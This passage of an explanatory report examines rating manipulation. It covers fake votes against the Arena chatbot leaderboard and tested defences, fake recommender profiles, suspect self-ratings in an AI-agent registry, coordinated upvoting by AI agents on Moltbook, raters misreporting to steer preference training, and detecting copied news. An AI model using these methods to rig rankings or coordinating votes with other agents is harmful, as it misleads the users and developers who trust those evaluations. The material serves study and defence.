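This test gave the attacker the models' true names and the full voting history. A more realistic test used 25 models, about 23,000 votes and a classifier that sometimes misidentified the models. An attacker with the voting history raised a target model by five places on average, and one who knew only the public scores raised it by three. Most of the target models ranked well below the top, so the results are weak evidence of how easily someone could push a model into first place.

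### The leaderboard's safeguards

Both teams warned the site's developers in 2024 and ran their attacks only on copies of the voting record. Huang and colleagues also worked with the developers on defences. The site already had bot protection, rate limits and some detection of malicious users, and it was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. The researchers estimated that an attack would cost about $440 without any of these defences, nearly all of it for building the classifier.

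One of their proposals was to give repeated prompts less weight or none. They estimated that each new prompt would then cost an attacker about $2.20, because it would require training a new classifier. At that price, the 10,000 prompts for the cheapest move in the table would cost $22,000. But Min and colleagues' classifier identified models about 79% of the time on prompts that weren't in its training data, so an attacker might avoid much of this expense.

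Another proposal was to compare each user's votes with the pattern expected from ordinary users. This caught attackers who voted at random in contests without their target model, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those contests. Publishing slightly altered scores would expose the imitators, but would make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else. Min and colleagues found that their attacker could also hide by casting about a fifth of the votes normally, which cut the detection rate to 20% and reduced the gain in rank by less than 15%. The method also assumes that honest users like much the same models, so someone with unusual taste may look like an attacker.

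Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes that contradict the current scores. The strictest version threw out any vote against a model with more than a 70% chance of winning, but the model the attacker was promoting still rose six or seven places. This filter would also distort honest results. If one model normally wins 75% of its contests with another, the filter removes every vote for the weaker model, so the stronger one appears to win 100% of the time.

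Arena's current rules mostly cover how it collects and publishes votes. According to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site waits for at least 1,000 votes before listing a model. It treats scores from pre-release tests as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. To protect the ranking, it can change how often a model appears. It also publishes its ranking code and part of its data so outsiders can check the results.

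The 1,000-vote minimum guards against chance more than against fake votes. Suppose a model has won 500 of 1,000 contests with equally rated opponents. A hundred fake wins would raise its score by about 32 points, compared with 0.7 points if it had won 25,000 of 50,000.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in May 2026 the site began counting votes from the 10% of ordinary chat sessions that it had started turning into side-by-side contests. Arena found that these voters favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been using, so it corrected the scores for both biases. It could do this because it knows where each answer appeared and who made each model, but it has no similar label showing which voters are fake.

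The policy and the FAQ do not mention logins, CAPTCHAs or bot detection, and no changelog entry from late April to late October 2026 reports the removal of manipulated votes. Arena may use such defences without describing them, so outsiders can't tell how well they work. TTS Arena, a leaderboard for speech models, states stricter rules. Voters must sign in with an account at least 30 days old, and their votes affect the ranking only when the prompt is unused and supplied by the site. The second rule stops attackers from choosing revealing prompts, but it also stops honest users from testing models on what they need.

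Companies can distort a ranking without fake votes. According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), some providers could test many private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena and withhold poor scores, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4.

### Fake profiles in recommender systems

Recommender systems faced this problem long before chatbots. In *shilling attacks*, people created fake customer profiles to promote a product or damage a competitor's. Many recommenders work by finding people with similar tastes, so a profile that rated only the target could be useless. Attackers therefore had each profile rate popular items as well, which made it resemble real customers and connected the target to them.

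In *CoSimRec*, Li, Shao and Lyu (2026) repeated a version of this attack on film ratings. Each fake profile linked an obscure film to 20 popular ones. When fake profiles were added at a rate of 5%, the success rate for placing the film in users' top 20 was zero. It rose to 5.5% when the rate was 10%, and to 97% when the rate was 20%. At 20%, the system was as good as before at finding other films that users liked, so a developer who checked only the general quality of recommendations would have seen no problem.

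Older studies usually measured how far fake profiles moved an item in the ranking. Li and colleagues also simulated what happens next, as the system shows the item to ordinary users and learns from their reactions. Their main simulation had 200 users, some of them coordinated accounts, and 1,000 items, 40 of which the coordinated accounts promoted. Over 30 rounds, these accounts concentrated their activity on shared targets within short periods. The researchers then compared the share of ordinary users' recommendations that went to the promoted items with the share in an otherwise identical run without the coordination:

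| Data used to set up the simulation | Random recommendations | Ranking by popularity | Ranking by popularity, personal match and other feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| News | 0.0 points | +2.6 points | +8.4 points |
| Films | 0.0 points | +14.1 points | +15.6 points |
| Music | 0.0 points | +47.0 points | +39.4 points |

Coordination gained nothing under the random recommender, which ignored feedback. With popularity ranking on the music data, the promoted items made up nearly half of all recommendations to ordinary users. That figure depends on the small population. When the researchers increased the number of users to 1,000 and kept the coordinated activity fixed, the effect on the music data shrank. The simulation measures only what users see. Their clicks came from a formula, so it can't show whether real people would have liked or believed the promoted items.

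Li and colleagues then tested several changes to the ranking. Penalising items that received synchronised activity reduced their exposure on all three datasets, under both kinds of feedback ranking. But the simulated penalty relied on perfect information about which activity was synchronised, which no real platform has. Making the lists more varied often had no effect and sometimes helped the promoted items, because it could push down their competitors instead.

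Even perfect detection of synchrony would not distinguish fake accounts from real people acting together. Li and colleagues point out that fans, protesters and people sharing emergency warnings also coordinate. They recommend that platforms slow the effect of coordination, audit it or look for other evidence instead of suppressing it automatically.

### Ratings with nothing underneath

Simulated attacks start with honest votes and add fake ones, so removing the fakes would restore the original result. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a real system that often had no honest result to restore. The system, ERC-8004, is a public registry where AI agents that offer services can list themselves and receive ratings. It runs on several blockchains, which are shared ledgers that anyone can write to for a small fee.

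The registry forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it can't stop an owner from opening a new digital wallet, sending it a little money and posting a rating from there. The researchers used that money trail. They flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same original funder, then recalculated every agent's rating without them. The data run from the registry's launch in early 2026 to May 13:

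| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Flagged reviewers | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged share of ratings | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents left with no ratings after removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting one rating | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

For most agents on two of the three blockchains, deleting the suspect ratings therefore leaves no information about what real customers thought. A marketplace would have to show these agents as "unrated" or fall back on their suspect scores.

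Ratings this sparse are also easy to change. If an agent has n ratings averaging m, and the highest possible rating is 100, the number of top ratings needed to raise its average to 90 is

n × (90 − m) / (100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 needs four more. The median agent needed one. The registry also accepts negative ratings and ratings above 100. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have brought that average to zero.

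A shared funder does not prove a shared owner, since an exchange or a platform can fund many strangers' wallets. But Xiong and colleagues found other signs of automation in the largest groups, whose members rated long lists of agents, reusing the same scores and labels. At least 98.7% of ratings on each blockchain included no evidence of a payment or a completed task. The researchers did not establish that anyone lost money by trusting a false rating.

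Among agents that still had ratings after the suspect ones were removed, the suspect ratings had raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum and lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The drop on BNB Smart Chain could have happened without sabotage, because most ratings there fell between 70 and 80, and an automated reviewer that gives every agent 75 lowers the score of an agent whose customers gave it 90.

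### When AI agents vote

On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, the accounts that post, comment and upvote are automated. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) covers 30 days of activity on the site in January and February 2026, with 11,874 agents and 57,465 posts. It classes a post as coordinated if a minimum number of agents acted on it within a short period soon after it appeared. Of these bursts of activity, 98.3% ended within a day.

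Posts classed as coordinated received 506% more early engagement than similar posts without a burst, and appeared 243% more often in the researchers' snapshots of the site's feeds. The first figure partly reflects the definition, because a post needs quick engagement to count as coordinated. The second is more informative, but an interesting post could attract both a burst of votes and a good position in the feed without any coordination. Mukherjee and colleagues therefore call the results associations and warn that nobody has confirmed which bursts were coordinated.

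Agents also make it harder to say what counts as a separate voter. One person can run many agents, and agents built on the same model may upvote the same post because they react alike, just as AI judges in Kohli's study made the same mistakes. Even if a platform verified that every agent had a different owner, it could still receive far fewer independent judgements than votes.

### How common the attacks are

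A simulation can estimate the effect of 27,000 fake votes, but it can't show whether anyone is casting them. Li and colleagues say that theirs does not measure how often manipulation happens on real platforms. Chatbot Arena told Huang and colleagues that it knew of no attempts to manipulate its leaderboard. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because the proposed tests failed to catch attackers who imitated ordinary voters.

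AI companies have a motive to manipulate rankings because a high rank brings publicity, and outsiders have one because they can bet on the results. Polymarket Explorer, which tracks a large betting site, lists a market on whether the next Claude Mythos model would enter Arena's leaderboard with a score of at least 1,530. People had traded about $77,500 on it.

The agent registry provides direct evidence of suspicious ratings on a large scale, but it was unusually easy to attack because a rating cost a few cents at most and reviewers didn't have to buy anything. Its percentages can't be applied to a site with logins and limits on use. They are uncertain even for the registry, because the method can flag strangers who share a funder and miss an attacker who funds each wallet separately. To get a better estimate, a platform would have to investigate who controls a random sample of accounts,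 including ones that look normal.

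## Collusion and shared bias among real raters

Even if a platform could verify that every account belonged to a different person, its ratings could still be much weaker evidence than the same number of independent ratings, because real people's judgements can depend on one another.

### One table, several explanations

Imagine that two raters compare the same 200 pairs of answers, each pair containing a warm answer and a plain one:

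| | Second rater chose warm | Second rater chose plain |
|---|---|---|
| First rater chose warm | 125 | 25 |
| First rater chose plain | 25 | 25 |

They agree on 150 pairs. If each had chosen the warm answer just as often but their choices were unrelated, they would have agreed on about 125. On 100 of the pairs they did judge independently, and each chose the warm answer half the time, which accounts for 25 pairs in every cell. The other 100 pairs concern emotional problems, and both raters chose the warm answer every time. At least four kinds of dependence could explain that:

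- Collusion: the raters agreed in a group chat to choose warm answers.
- Exaggeration: both mildly prefer warmth in these cases and would honestly choose it 70% of the time, but each always chooses it to push the model further. They have never been in contact.
- Copying: one rater sincerely prefers the warm answers, and the other repeats those ratings to save effort.
- Shared conditions: the instructions tell both raters that a good reply to a distressed person opens with sympathy, so they choose the sympathetic answer even when its advice is bad.

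Two people who separately and sincerely judged the warm answers better would produce the same table. *Incentivizing an Unknown Crowd* (2021) concludes that nobody can detect collusion without correct answers to compare against. This is right about the table alone, but a platform might detect collusion from other records, such as messages between raters. The cause matters because a developer might, for example, dismiss colluders but should rewrite misleading instructions.

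### Exaggeration, means and medians

Seven raters say how warm a chatbot should be, on a scale from 0 to 100. Their honest answers are 40, 45, 48, 50, 52, 55 and 60, so the mean and the median (the middle answer) are both 50. If the rater who wants 60 says 100 instead, the mean rises to 55.7, which is closer to 60. The median stays at 50 because three answers are still above it.

A rater acting alone can move this median only by giving a number on the other side of it, which makes the result worse for that rater. If the person who wants 48 says 100, the median rises from 50 to 52. But any four of the seven raters can together set the median to any number they agree on. The median also doesn't reflect how strongly people feel, so a mild majority can outweigh a minority with much more at stake.

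### How preference training can reward misreporting

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) analyses exaggeration in preference training. In its model, each rater has a private weight for every quality of an answer, such as brevity or warmth, and values the answer at the weighted sum of its qualities. Raters compare pairs of answers, and their choices follow the Bradley-Terry formula. A strategic rater chooses as if their weights were different, to get a model they like better. The developer wants the model with the highest average value across raters. A training method is *strategyproof* if no rater can expect a better model by misreporting, whatever the others do.

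They show with two raters that some existing methods fail this test. One rater cares only about one quality, here called brevity, and the other only about warmth:

| | Brevity | Warmth | Average value, honest reports | Average value, after the misreport |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 | 0.375 |

When both raters report honestly, the model learns to give answer A. The brevity rater then pretends to dislike warmth as much as the warmth rater likes it. The two warmth weights cancel, so the model learns to give answer B. The brevity rater's true value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the warmth rater's falls from 0.5 to zero.

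One rater who misreports their preferences can do almost total damage. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a case in which one answer has a trace of something a rater wants and is also the only answer with a second quality, which nobody values. The rater claims to care intensely about that second quality, so the model learns to give that answer, which is worthless to everyone else. This worst case depends on one rater being able to claim a preference as strong as all the others' combined.

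Raters who choose between two answers can exaggerate a preference by choosing more consistently. If a rater would honestly choose the briefer answer 73% of the time, the gap between the two answers' scores is 1. Choosing it 99% of the time implies a gap of 4.6.

Raters can also gain by reporting false comparisons. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), ordinary reward training can implicitly rank answers by a *Borda count*, which scores each answer by the number of comparisons it wins and gives raters a reason to misreport. Suppose five raters compare four answers. Three rank them A, B, C, D, and two rank them B, A, C, D. Answer A wins 13 comparisons and B wins 12. If one of B's two supporters falsely says that C and D are also better than A, A drops to 11 wins and B comes first.

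### What protection costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, the average value any strategyproof method achieves in the worst case is at most 1/k of what the best model would achieve. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem from voting theory. If a voting rule can choose among three or more options and no voter can ever gain by lying, then a single voter decides every outcome. Suppose that voter is one of ten raters. Answer A is worth 1 to the voter and nothing to anyone else, while answer B is worth 0.99 to the voter and 1 to everyone else. The rule picks A, with an average value of 0.1, although B would have given 0.999. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that choosing at random doesn't avoid the limit.

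They get round it by adding an assumption: training can adjust each quality of the model's answers independently of the others. Their method, Pessimistic Median of MLEs, then works in four steps:

1. Estimate each rater's weights from that rater's choices alone.
2. Put a margin of error around each estimate.
3. For each quality, take the median weight across raters.
4. Choose the model that does best under the least favourable median within those margins.

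If the developer knew every rater's reported weights exactly, a rater acting alone could not gain by misreporting. In practice, estimation errors make some gain possible. The upper limit on that gain shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons each rater makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. Part of the limit on how far the model can fall short of the best one shrinks as more raters join, but another part grows. To keep the growing part constant with four times as many raters, a developer would need 16 times as many comparisons from each.

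The assumption that qualities are independent is hard to meet, since more detailed answers, for example, are usually longer. The limits also contain unspecified constants, so a developer can't use them to work out how many comparisons are enough. The method also requires a record of who made each rating, so it can't be used if the developer has already removed the IDs.

It also protects only against raters who act alone. Suppose one rater badly wants more detail and slightly dislikes warmth, another badly wants more warmth and slightly dislikes detail, and a third slightly dislikes both. If all three report honestly, each quality loses two to one. But if the first two agree to support both qualities, both win, and each of those raters gets the quality they badly want in exchange for accepting one they slightly dislike.

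*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) is more reassuring about ordinary preference training. It shows that, under certain assumptions, the trained model has the same average effect as picking a rater at random for each question and following that rater's choice. Raters who always choose the answer they prefer already express that preference as strongly as they can, and flipping a vote only makes the answer they dislike more common.

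The two analyses differ partly because Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, whereas Wojtowicz and colleagues assume that it sometimes gives the lower-scoring one. This suggests that the incentive to misreport grows as developers train a model harder towards the highest score. Wojtowicz and colleagues also tested a version that weights every rater equally on four sets of real choices, one of them from 2,387 people comparing chatbot answers. The equal-weight version lost only a limited fraction of the achievable average value, although in theory the loss can be almost total. But their result requires that a rater's weight not depend on what they report, and users who can submit unlimited ratings can increase their own weight.

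### Paying for informative agreement

A median does little to prevent copying, since raters who copy to save effort may not care how the model turns out. *Peer prediction* is designed to encourage effort without an answer key by paying raters according to how their reports relate to other raters' reports. Paying for agreement alone would encourage everyone to guess the popular answer, so the payment has to reward agreement that carries information.

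Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, designed such a payment for comparisons like those used in preference training. Suppose a rater compares answers A and B. The system finds a colleague who compared a third answer, C, with B, and another who compared C with A. If the rater chose A, that is evidence that A is good and B is bad, so C should beat B more often than it beats A. The payment is

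payment = s × t − s × u

where s is +1 if the rater chose A over B, t is +1 if a colleague chose C over B, and u is +1 if the other colleague chose C over A. Each is −1 for the opposite choice. The table shows the average payment per comparison if the three answers are equally likely to be in any order of quality, and a careful rater picks the better of two answers 80% of the time:

| What every rater does | Average payment |
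|---|---|
| Judges carefully and reports honestly | 0.24 |
| Always reports +1 | 0 |
| Judges carefully and reports the opposite | 0.24 |
| Chooses the longer answer without reading | 0.67 |

Always giving the same report earns nothing because the bonus and the penalty cancel. Chen and colleagues prove that a rater who expects the others to be honest does best by being honest too. Honesty also pays more than any other stable pattern in which all raters follow the same strategy, except the one in which they all reverse their judgements. This exception is unavoidable for a large class of payment schemes. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that if the system doesn't know in advance how judgements are distributed, honesty can't pay more than an agreement to relabel the answers.

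Choosing the longer answer is a more practical threat, because it takes almost no effort and raters can settle on it without talking to one another. They earn more this way than by working honestly, because length is easy to measure and they all agree on it perfectly. The proof by Chen and colleagues doesn't cover this case, since it assumes that raters have only their own judgement of quality to go on. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, prove that every payment rule has this weakness if it uses only the raters' reports and needs no advance knowledge of how judgements are distributed. Under any such rule, there are situations in which everyone earns more by coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to observe. Students who grade one another's essays, for instance, could all count grammatical mistakes.

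### Replies to the coordination problem

Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, redesigned the payment for yes-or-no judgements so that honesty pays more than any other stable pattern. Their scheme builds on the original form of peer prediction, which requires the system to know how judgements are distributed. Raters also usually notice more than a yes-or-no report can express. Frongillo, Kash and Monroe (2025), in *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports*, found that under several well-known schemes this eliminates most of the stable patterns that earlier proofs relied on. They propose a scheme that preserves more of them.

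*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (2025) gives an example in which at least 45 of 100 raters must collude before every member of the group can expect to gain, given what each has seen. The minimum depends on the scoring rule, so a designer can choose a rule that requires a larger group. This helps against deliberate collusion by a minority, but not when all raters gradually adopt the same shortcut.

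Gao and colleagues propose spot checks instead. A trusted evaluator judges a random sample of the items, and raters earn more on those items if they match the evaluator. On all the others they get a flat payment. Careful work then pays if

share of items checked × extra pay for careful work when checked > cost of the effort

Suppose a rater values the effort of careful reading at 10 cents, and careful reading earns 50 cents more on average when an item is checked. The evaluator then has to check just over 20% of the items to make careful reading worthwhile. Because each rater is checked individually, the reward for careful work doesn't depend on what the others do. Gao and colleagues prove that, for the schemes they examined, paying for agreement on the unchecked items never reduces the number of checks needed, because it gives raters a reason to stay with a group that has settled on a shortcut.

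Experiments on peer prediction have had mixed results. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown cite several in which people reported honestly, and one, described in *Trick or Treat* by Gao, Mao and colleagues, in which people playing a repeated online game coordinated on uninformative answers. Wright and colleagues used spot checks for peer grading in a large class over three years. But spot checks require an evaluator who is right, or at least wrong in different ways from the raters, because an evaluator who follows the same mistaken instructions will reward the shared mistake.

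### Raters who work under the same conditions

Shared conditions are hard to detect because everyone may be honest and careful. *Manipulation-Resistant Oracles via Continuous Peer Prediction* (Song, Rolandi and colleagues, 2026) studies a similar problem with sensors that estimate soil carbon, which landowners are paid for. Drying the soil before measurement makes most of the sensors' models overestimate the carbon. If the true value is 20 and drying adds 5 to every reading, all the sensors read 25, just as they would if the true value were 25. But if one sensor reacts twice as strongly to drying as another, they read 30 and 25. Someone who knows how each sensor reacts can then work out that the true value is 20.

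Song and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, a payment rule based only on the readings can deter this manipulation only if the sensors react differently. The equivalent for raters would be to have groups judge the same answers under different instructions or workloads. A developer could then compare the groups to see how those conditions affect the ratings. Adding more raters under the same conditions would not reveal this effect.

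Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), for example, suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that raters under sustained psychological strain may come to prefer answers that offer immediate sympathy and unconditional validation. If 20% of the ratings come from people in that state, and it makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the validating answer, that answer's overall share rises by 3 points. Adding more raters who work under the same conditions would not reduce this increase.

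Correlation between raters also makes estimates less precise. In one illustration, 1,000 raters work in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, and provide only as much precision as about 48 independent raters. Training can also magnify a small shift in preferences. If the validating answer's share rises from 50% to 53%, its reward score rises by 0.12 relative to the other answer's. The effect on the trained model depends on the penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty strength of 0.1, that gain multiplies the odds of the validating answer by about 3.3, which would raise an even chance to 77%.

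All these figures are illustrative. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present the idea as a hypothesis, and most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, not from people who compare chatbot answers. They predict that raters' preference for validation should grow with their exposure to distressing material, which only companies with internal records can check. They also predict that affected models should be especially validating towards distressed users but not on neutral questions, which outsiders can test. That pattern could also have other causes, such as a company's deliberate choice to make its model more comforting. The hypothesis would lose support if ratings stayed stable over time once analysts accounted for changes in topic, model and instructions.

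### Removing inconsistent raters

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that removing careless raters to clean up the data can change the result as well as reduce noise. They used an existing dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were, from 0 to 100. When two prompts had the same meaning but different wording, 16.7% of the raters' paired scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

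The less consistent half of the raters gave harm scores that were about 13 points lower on average. Removing highly inconsistent raters therefore raised the average scores and flipped the majority's harm label for 18.6% of the prompts. Carelessness in this dataset skewed scores downward, so adding more ratings of the same kind would not have cancelled out the error.

The new labels aren't necessarily better. Part of the link may be mechanical, because someone who scores nearly everything above 90 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves a trained model. They recommend asking raters the same question again later, in different words or with the options in a different order. These tests can reveal raters who have no settled view, but not colluders who stick to their plan or honest raters who all misunderstand "helpful" in the same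 way.

### When organised agreement is sincere

Treating all coordinated ratings as suspect would also discount sincere ones. Members of a disability group might campaign against chatbot answers that they find demeaning. Doctors might all reject an answer that recommends antibiotics for flu because they learned from the same research. The agreement has a common cause in both cases, but each person still endorses the judgement. An open campaign isn't collusion, because nobody claims that the judgements were made independently. As with the fans who vote together, it shows how many people care enough to take part, not what all users prefer. On a question of fact, agreement among a thousand doctors adds no evidence beyond the research and clinical experience behind their view.

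A private retest, with new wording and nothing at stake, could help separate the possible causes. Sincere raters should mostly repeat their judgements. Colluders should drift back towards their own views, exaggerators should become less one-sided, and copyists should no longer match the person they copied. Raters misled by shared instructions would also repeat their judgements, so a developer would have to change the instructions and check whether the raters still agree. New cases that no organiser has mentioned also help, because people who hold a principle can apply it to them, while people who only agreed on a list of answers have no agreed answer to give. The best test of a professional consensus on facts is how well its judgements predict outcomes that nobody knew at the time. None of these tests is conclusive, since colluders may suspect a retest and honest people change their minds.

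Even proof of sincerity would not settle how much influence a group should have. Syed, Zanker and Silaghi (2026), in *Rules Before Oracles*, simulated a public vote in which every participant had a verified identity and saw a selection of others' arguments. When a coalition flooded the system with arguments that all gave the same reason, the share of current reasons that voters saw dropped from 81% to 34% under the simplest weighting rule. A coalition of real people who sincerely believed their arguments could have the same effect.

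## Removing duplicates and counting each source once

Flooding works when a system treats every repeat as a new argument. The most direct remedy is *deduplication*, which means finding copies and removing them or counting them as one. Exact copies are easy to find because software can compute a short fingerprint of each text and keep one text per fingerprint. But trimming a sentence or dropping the news agency's name changes the fingerprint, so developers usually search for near-copies as well.

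### Finding near-copies

A program starts by cutting each text into overlapping runs of words, known as *shingles*. Take two short reports and runs of three words:

- Report A: The mayor opened the new bridge on Monday.
- Report B: The mayor opened the new bridge on Tuesday.

Each report has six shingles. The first five, from "the mayor opened" to "new bridge on", appear in both. The last is "bridge on Monday" in A and "bridge on Tuesday" in B, which makes seven different shingles in all. The *Jaccard similarity* is the number of shared shingles divided by the number of different ones:

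similarity = 5 / 7 ≈ 0.71

Identical texts score 1, and texts with no shingle in common score 0.

Comparing full lists of shingles is slow in a large archive. *MinHash* replaces each list with a short signature. The program gives every shingle a random number and records the smallest number in each report. For reports A and B, these smallest numbers match only if the lowest-numbered of the seven shingles is one of the five they share. The chance of that is 5/7, which is the Jaccard similarity. A single numbering gives only a match or a mismatch, so the program repeats this with other numberings. With 64 numberings, A and B would match on about 46, and the share of matches would typically be within about 0.06 of the true similarity.

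An archive of 200,000 texts still contains 20 billion pairs. Locality-sensitive hashing avoids most of these comparisons by sorting texts into bins according to parts of their signatures. The program compares only texts that share a bin, then joins the matching pairs into groups. If A matches B and B matches C, all three go into one group, even if A and C do not match directly.

The bridge example also shows two limits of the method. Reports A and B look like near-copies even though they disagree about the day, which may be the point in dispute. A report that reads "On Monday the mayor cut the ribbon on a new bridge" has the same content as A, but its similarity to A is zero because the two share no three-word run.

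### How the method performs on news

Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 articles, published by 6,877 outlets from 2017 to 2019, had a near-copy at another outlet. They used five-word shingles from the start of each article, 64 numberings and a threshold of 0.6. The exact threshold mattered little, since 0.5 gave 19.9% and 0.7 gave 17.4%.

When the researchers labelled 150 of the matched pairs, 123 were real cases of copying. The other 27 shared only standard text, such as login pages and paywall notices. Deleting every line that occurred in at least 20 articles raised the share of correct matches from 82% to 97%, while the share of linked articles stayed at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs without seeing the drafts and agreed with each other every time on whether a pair involved real copying. Joining pairs into groups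 caused few problems, since 98% of the articles in groups of three or more closely matched the earliest one.

To see what the detector missed, the researchers made altered copies of 200 articles. They first edited each article as a client newspaper might, removing the agency credit, the first line and the last 30%. The detector linked 92% of these reprints to their originals. Three language models then rewrote the same articles with instructions to keep every fact, name and number. The detector linked none of these 600 rewrites to their originals. Typical similarity to the original was 0.81 for reprints and about 0.05 for rewrites. A count of near-copies in today's news could therefore miss much more copying than the same count did for 2017 to 2019, when rewriting an article took a person some time.

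### Looking for new names and figures

A rewrite changes the words but tends to keep the names, dates and numbers. A reporter who covers the same event separately usually adds some, such as another witness or a different estimate. Metales and colleagues turned this into a second test:

novelty = names, figures and quotations that appear only in the later report / all names, figures and quotations in the later report

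If the later report contains ten such items and two are new, its novelty is 0.2. The test flags anything below 0.4 as a copy.

| Later report | Typical novelty | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by the model phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details | 0.31 | 74% |
| Journalist's article based on the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

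The third row is the most worrying for ordinary news. Journalists who work from a wire story or press release normally add names and figures of their own, so their articles resemble separate reporting. The additions may be good evidence on other points, but the central claim still has one source, and the test would have counted two in 52 of 63 cases. The second row shows that an attacker can sometimes evade the test by inventing a witness. The test also ignores what a report asserts, so it does not distinguish "the minister confirmed" from "the minister denied".

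Metales and colleagues tried comparing meaning instead of names, using several *embedding* models, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. They found that independent reports of one event were almost as similar to each other as rewrites were to their originals. For journalists' articles based on the same source, plain shingles worked best, because some journalists keep long passages. Given one such article and one independent report, the shingle test scored the article as more similar 90% of the time, compared with 61–63% for tests based on names. A developer therefore has good reason to run both tests. Even together they cannot settle every case, because one cannot in general tell from the content of two matching reports whether they share a source, as Bara proved.

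### Counting reports, counting groups or using a judge

A system that has grouped its reports still needs a rule for deciding which claims to accept. Metales and colleagues compared several rules in a simulated news stream from which a small model kept learning. Lies made up 30% of the claims. A copied lie had one original and ten copies, while half of the true claims had only a single source. The simulation recognised copies at the rates measured on real articles, 92% for lightly edited ones and zero for reworded ones. The table gives the percentage of claims that each rule accepted:

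| Rule | True claims | Copied lies | Reworded lies | Lies from two colluding outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept after three reports | 25 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Accept after two groups | 50 | 57 | 100 | 100 |
| phi4 judges all the reports | 51 | 57 | 67 | 60 |
| phi4 judges one report per group | 50 | 33 | 67 | 60 |

Counting reports was the worst rule because it accepted every copied lie but only a quarter of the true claims. It rejected the colluding outlets' claims only because the simulation had two such outlets and the rule required three reports.

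Counting groups fails for a less obvious reason. Each copy that the detector misses looks like a new source, and with ten copies the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.92^10 ≈ 57%

An attacker can raise that chance by sending more copies, and with thirty it would be 92%. The rule also rejects every true claim that has only one source.

Showing a language model one report from each group worked better. It reduced acceptance of copied lies by 10 to 24 percentage points across four judges, and acceptance of truths by at most 4.2 points. The gain was largest for phi4 and smallest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which already accepted most single reports. The judges accepted reworded lies as often as before because the text detector had not grouped them. The method didn't help against collusion either, because the two outlets had not copied each other.

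In a further experiment, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real articles and ran both detectors on them. Keeping one report per group cut the share of reworded lies that phi4 accepted from 67% to 14%, or to 34% if the rewriter had invented details. The share of copied lies it accepted fell from 57% to 9%, but that result is partly circular because the same text detector had found the groups of copies. The rate for collusion barely changed, from 62% to 61%.

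The reworded lies fell further than the researchers' simulation of the names test had predicted, partly because missed copies tended to cluster. Some articles are harder to recognise than others, however a model rewrites them. Among 20 sets of ten rewrites, the names test missed at least one copy in 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if its misses had been independent.

Removing the copies lowered the share of true claims that the judges accepted. The share fell by 2.4 points for phi4, but from 34% to 24% for Llama 3.2. Llama 3.2 had accepted some of those claims only because several outlets repeated them, which is a bad reason to accept even a true claim.

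### What shared errors reveal

Text comparison is of little use for a table of facts or a list of ratings, which contain no prose to compare. Database researchers faced this problem well before language models. In 2009, Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, showed how to infer copying from mistakes that sources have in common. They illustrated it with five sources that list where five computer scientists work, of which only source 1 is right about everyone:

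| Scientist | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 | Source 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
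| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gets the entries for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy wrong, because sources 4 and 5 copied source 3. Sources 1 and 2 agree on three entries, but all three are true, and two careful sources would often agree on true entries even if neither copied the other. There is usually one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources seldom make the same mistake.

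The strength of this clue follows from Bayes' rule. Suppose each source gets 20% of its own entries wrong, ten wrong answers are equally likely, and a copier copies 80% of its entries:

| Two sources' entries | Probability if independent | Probability if one copies the other | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
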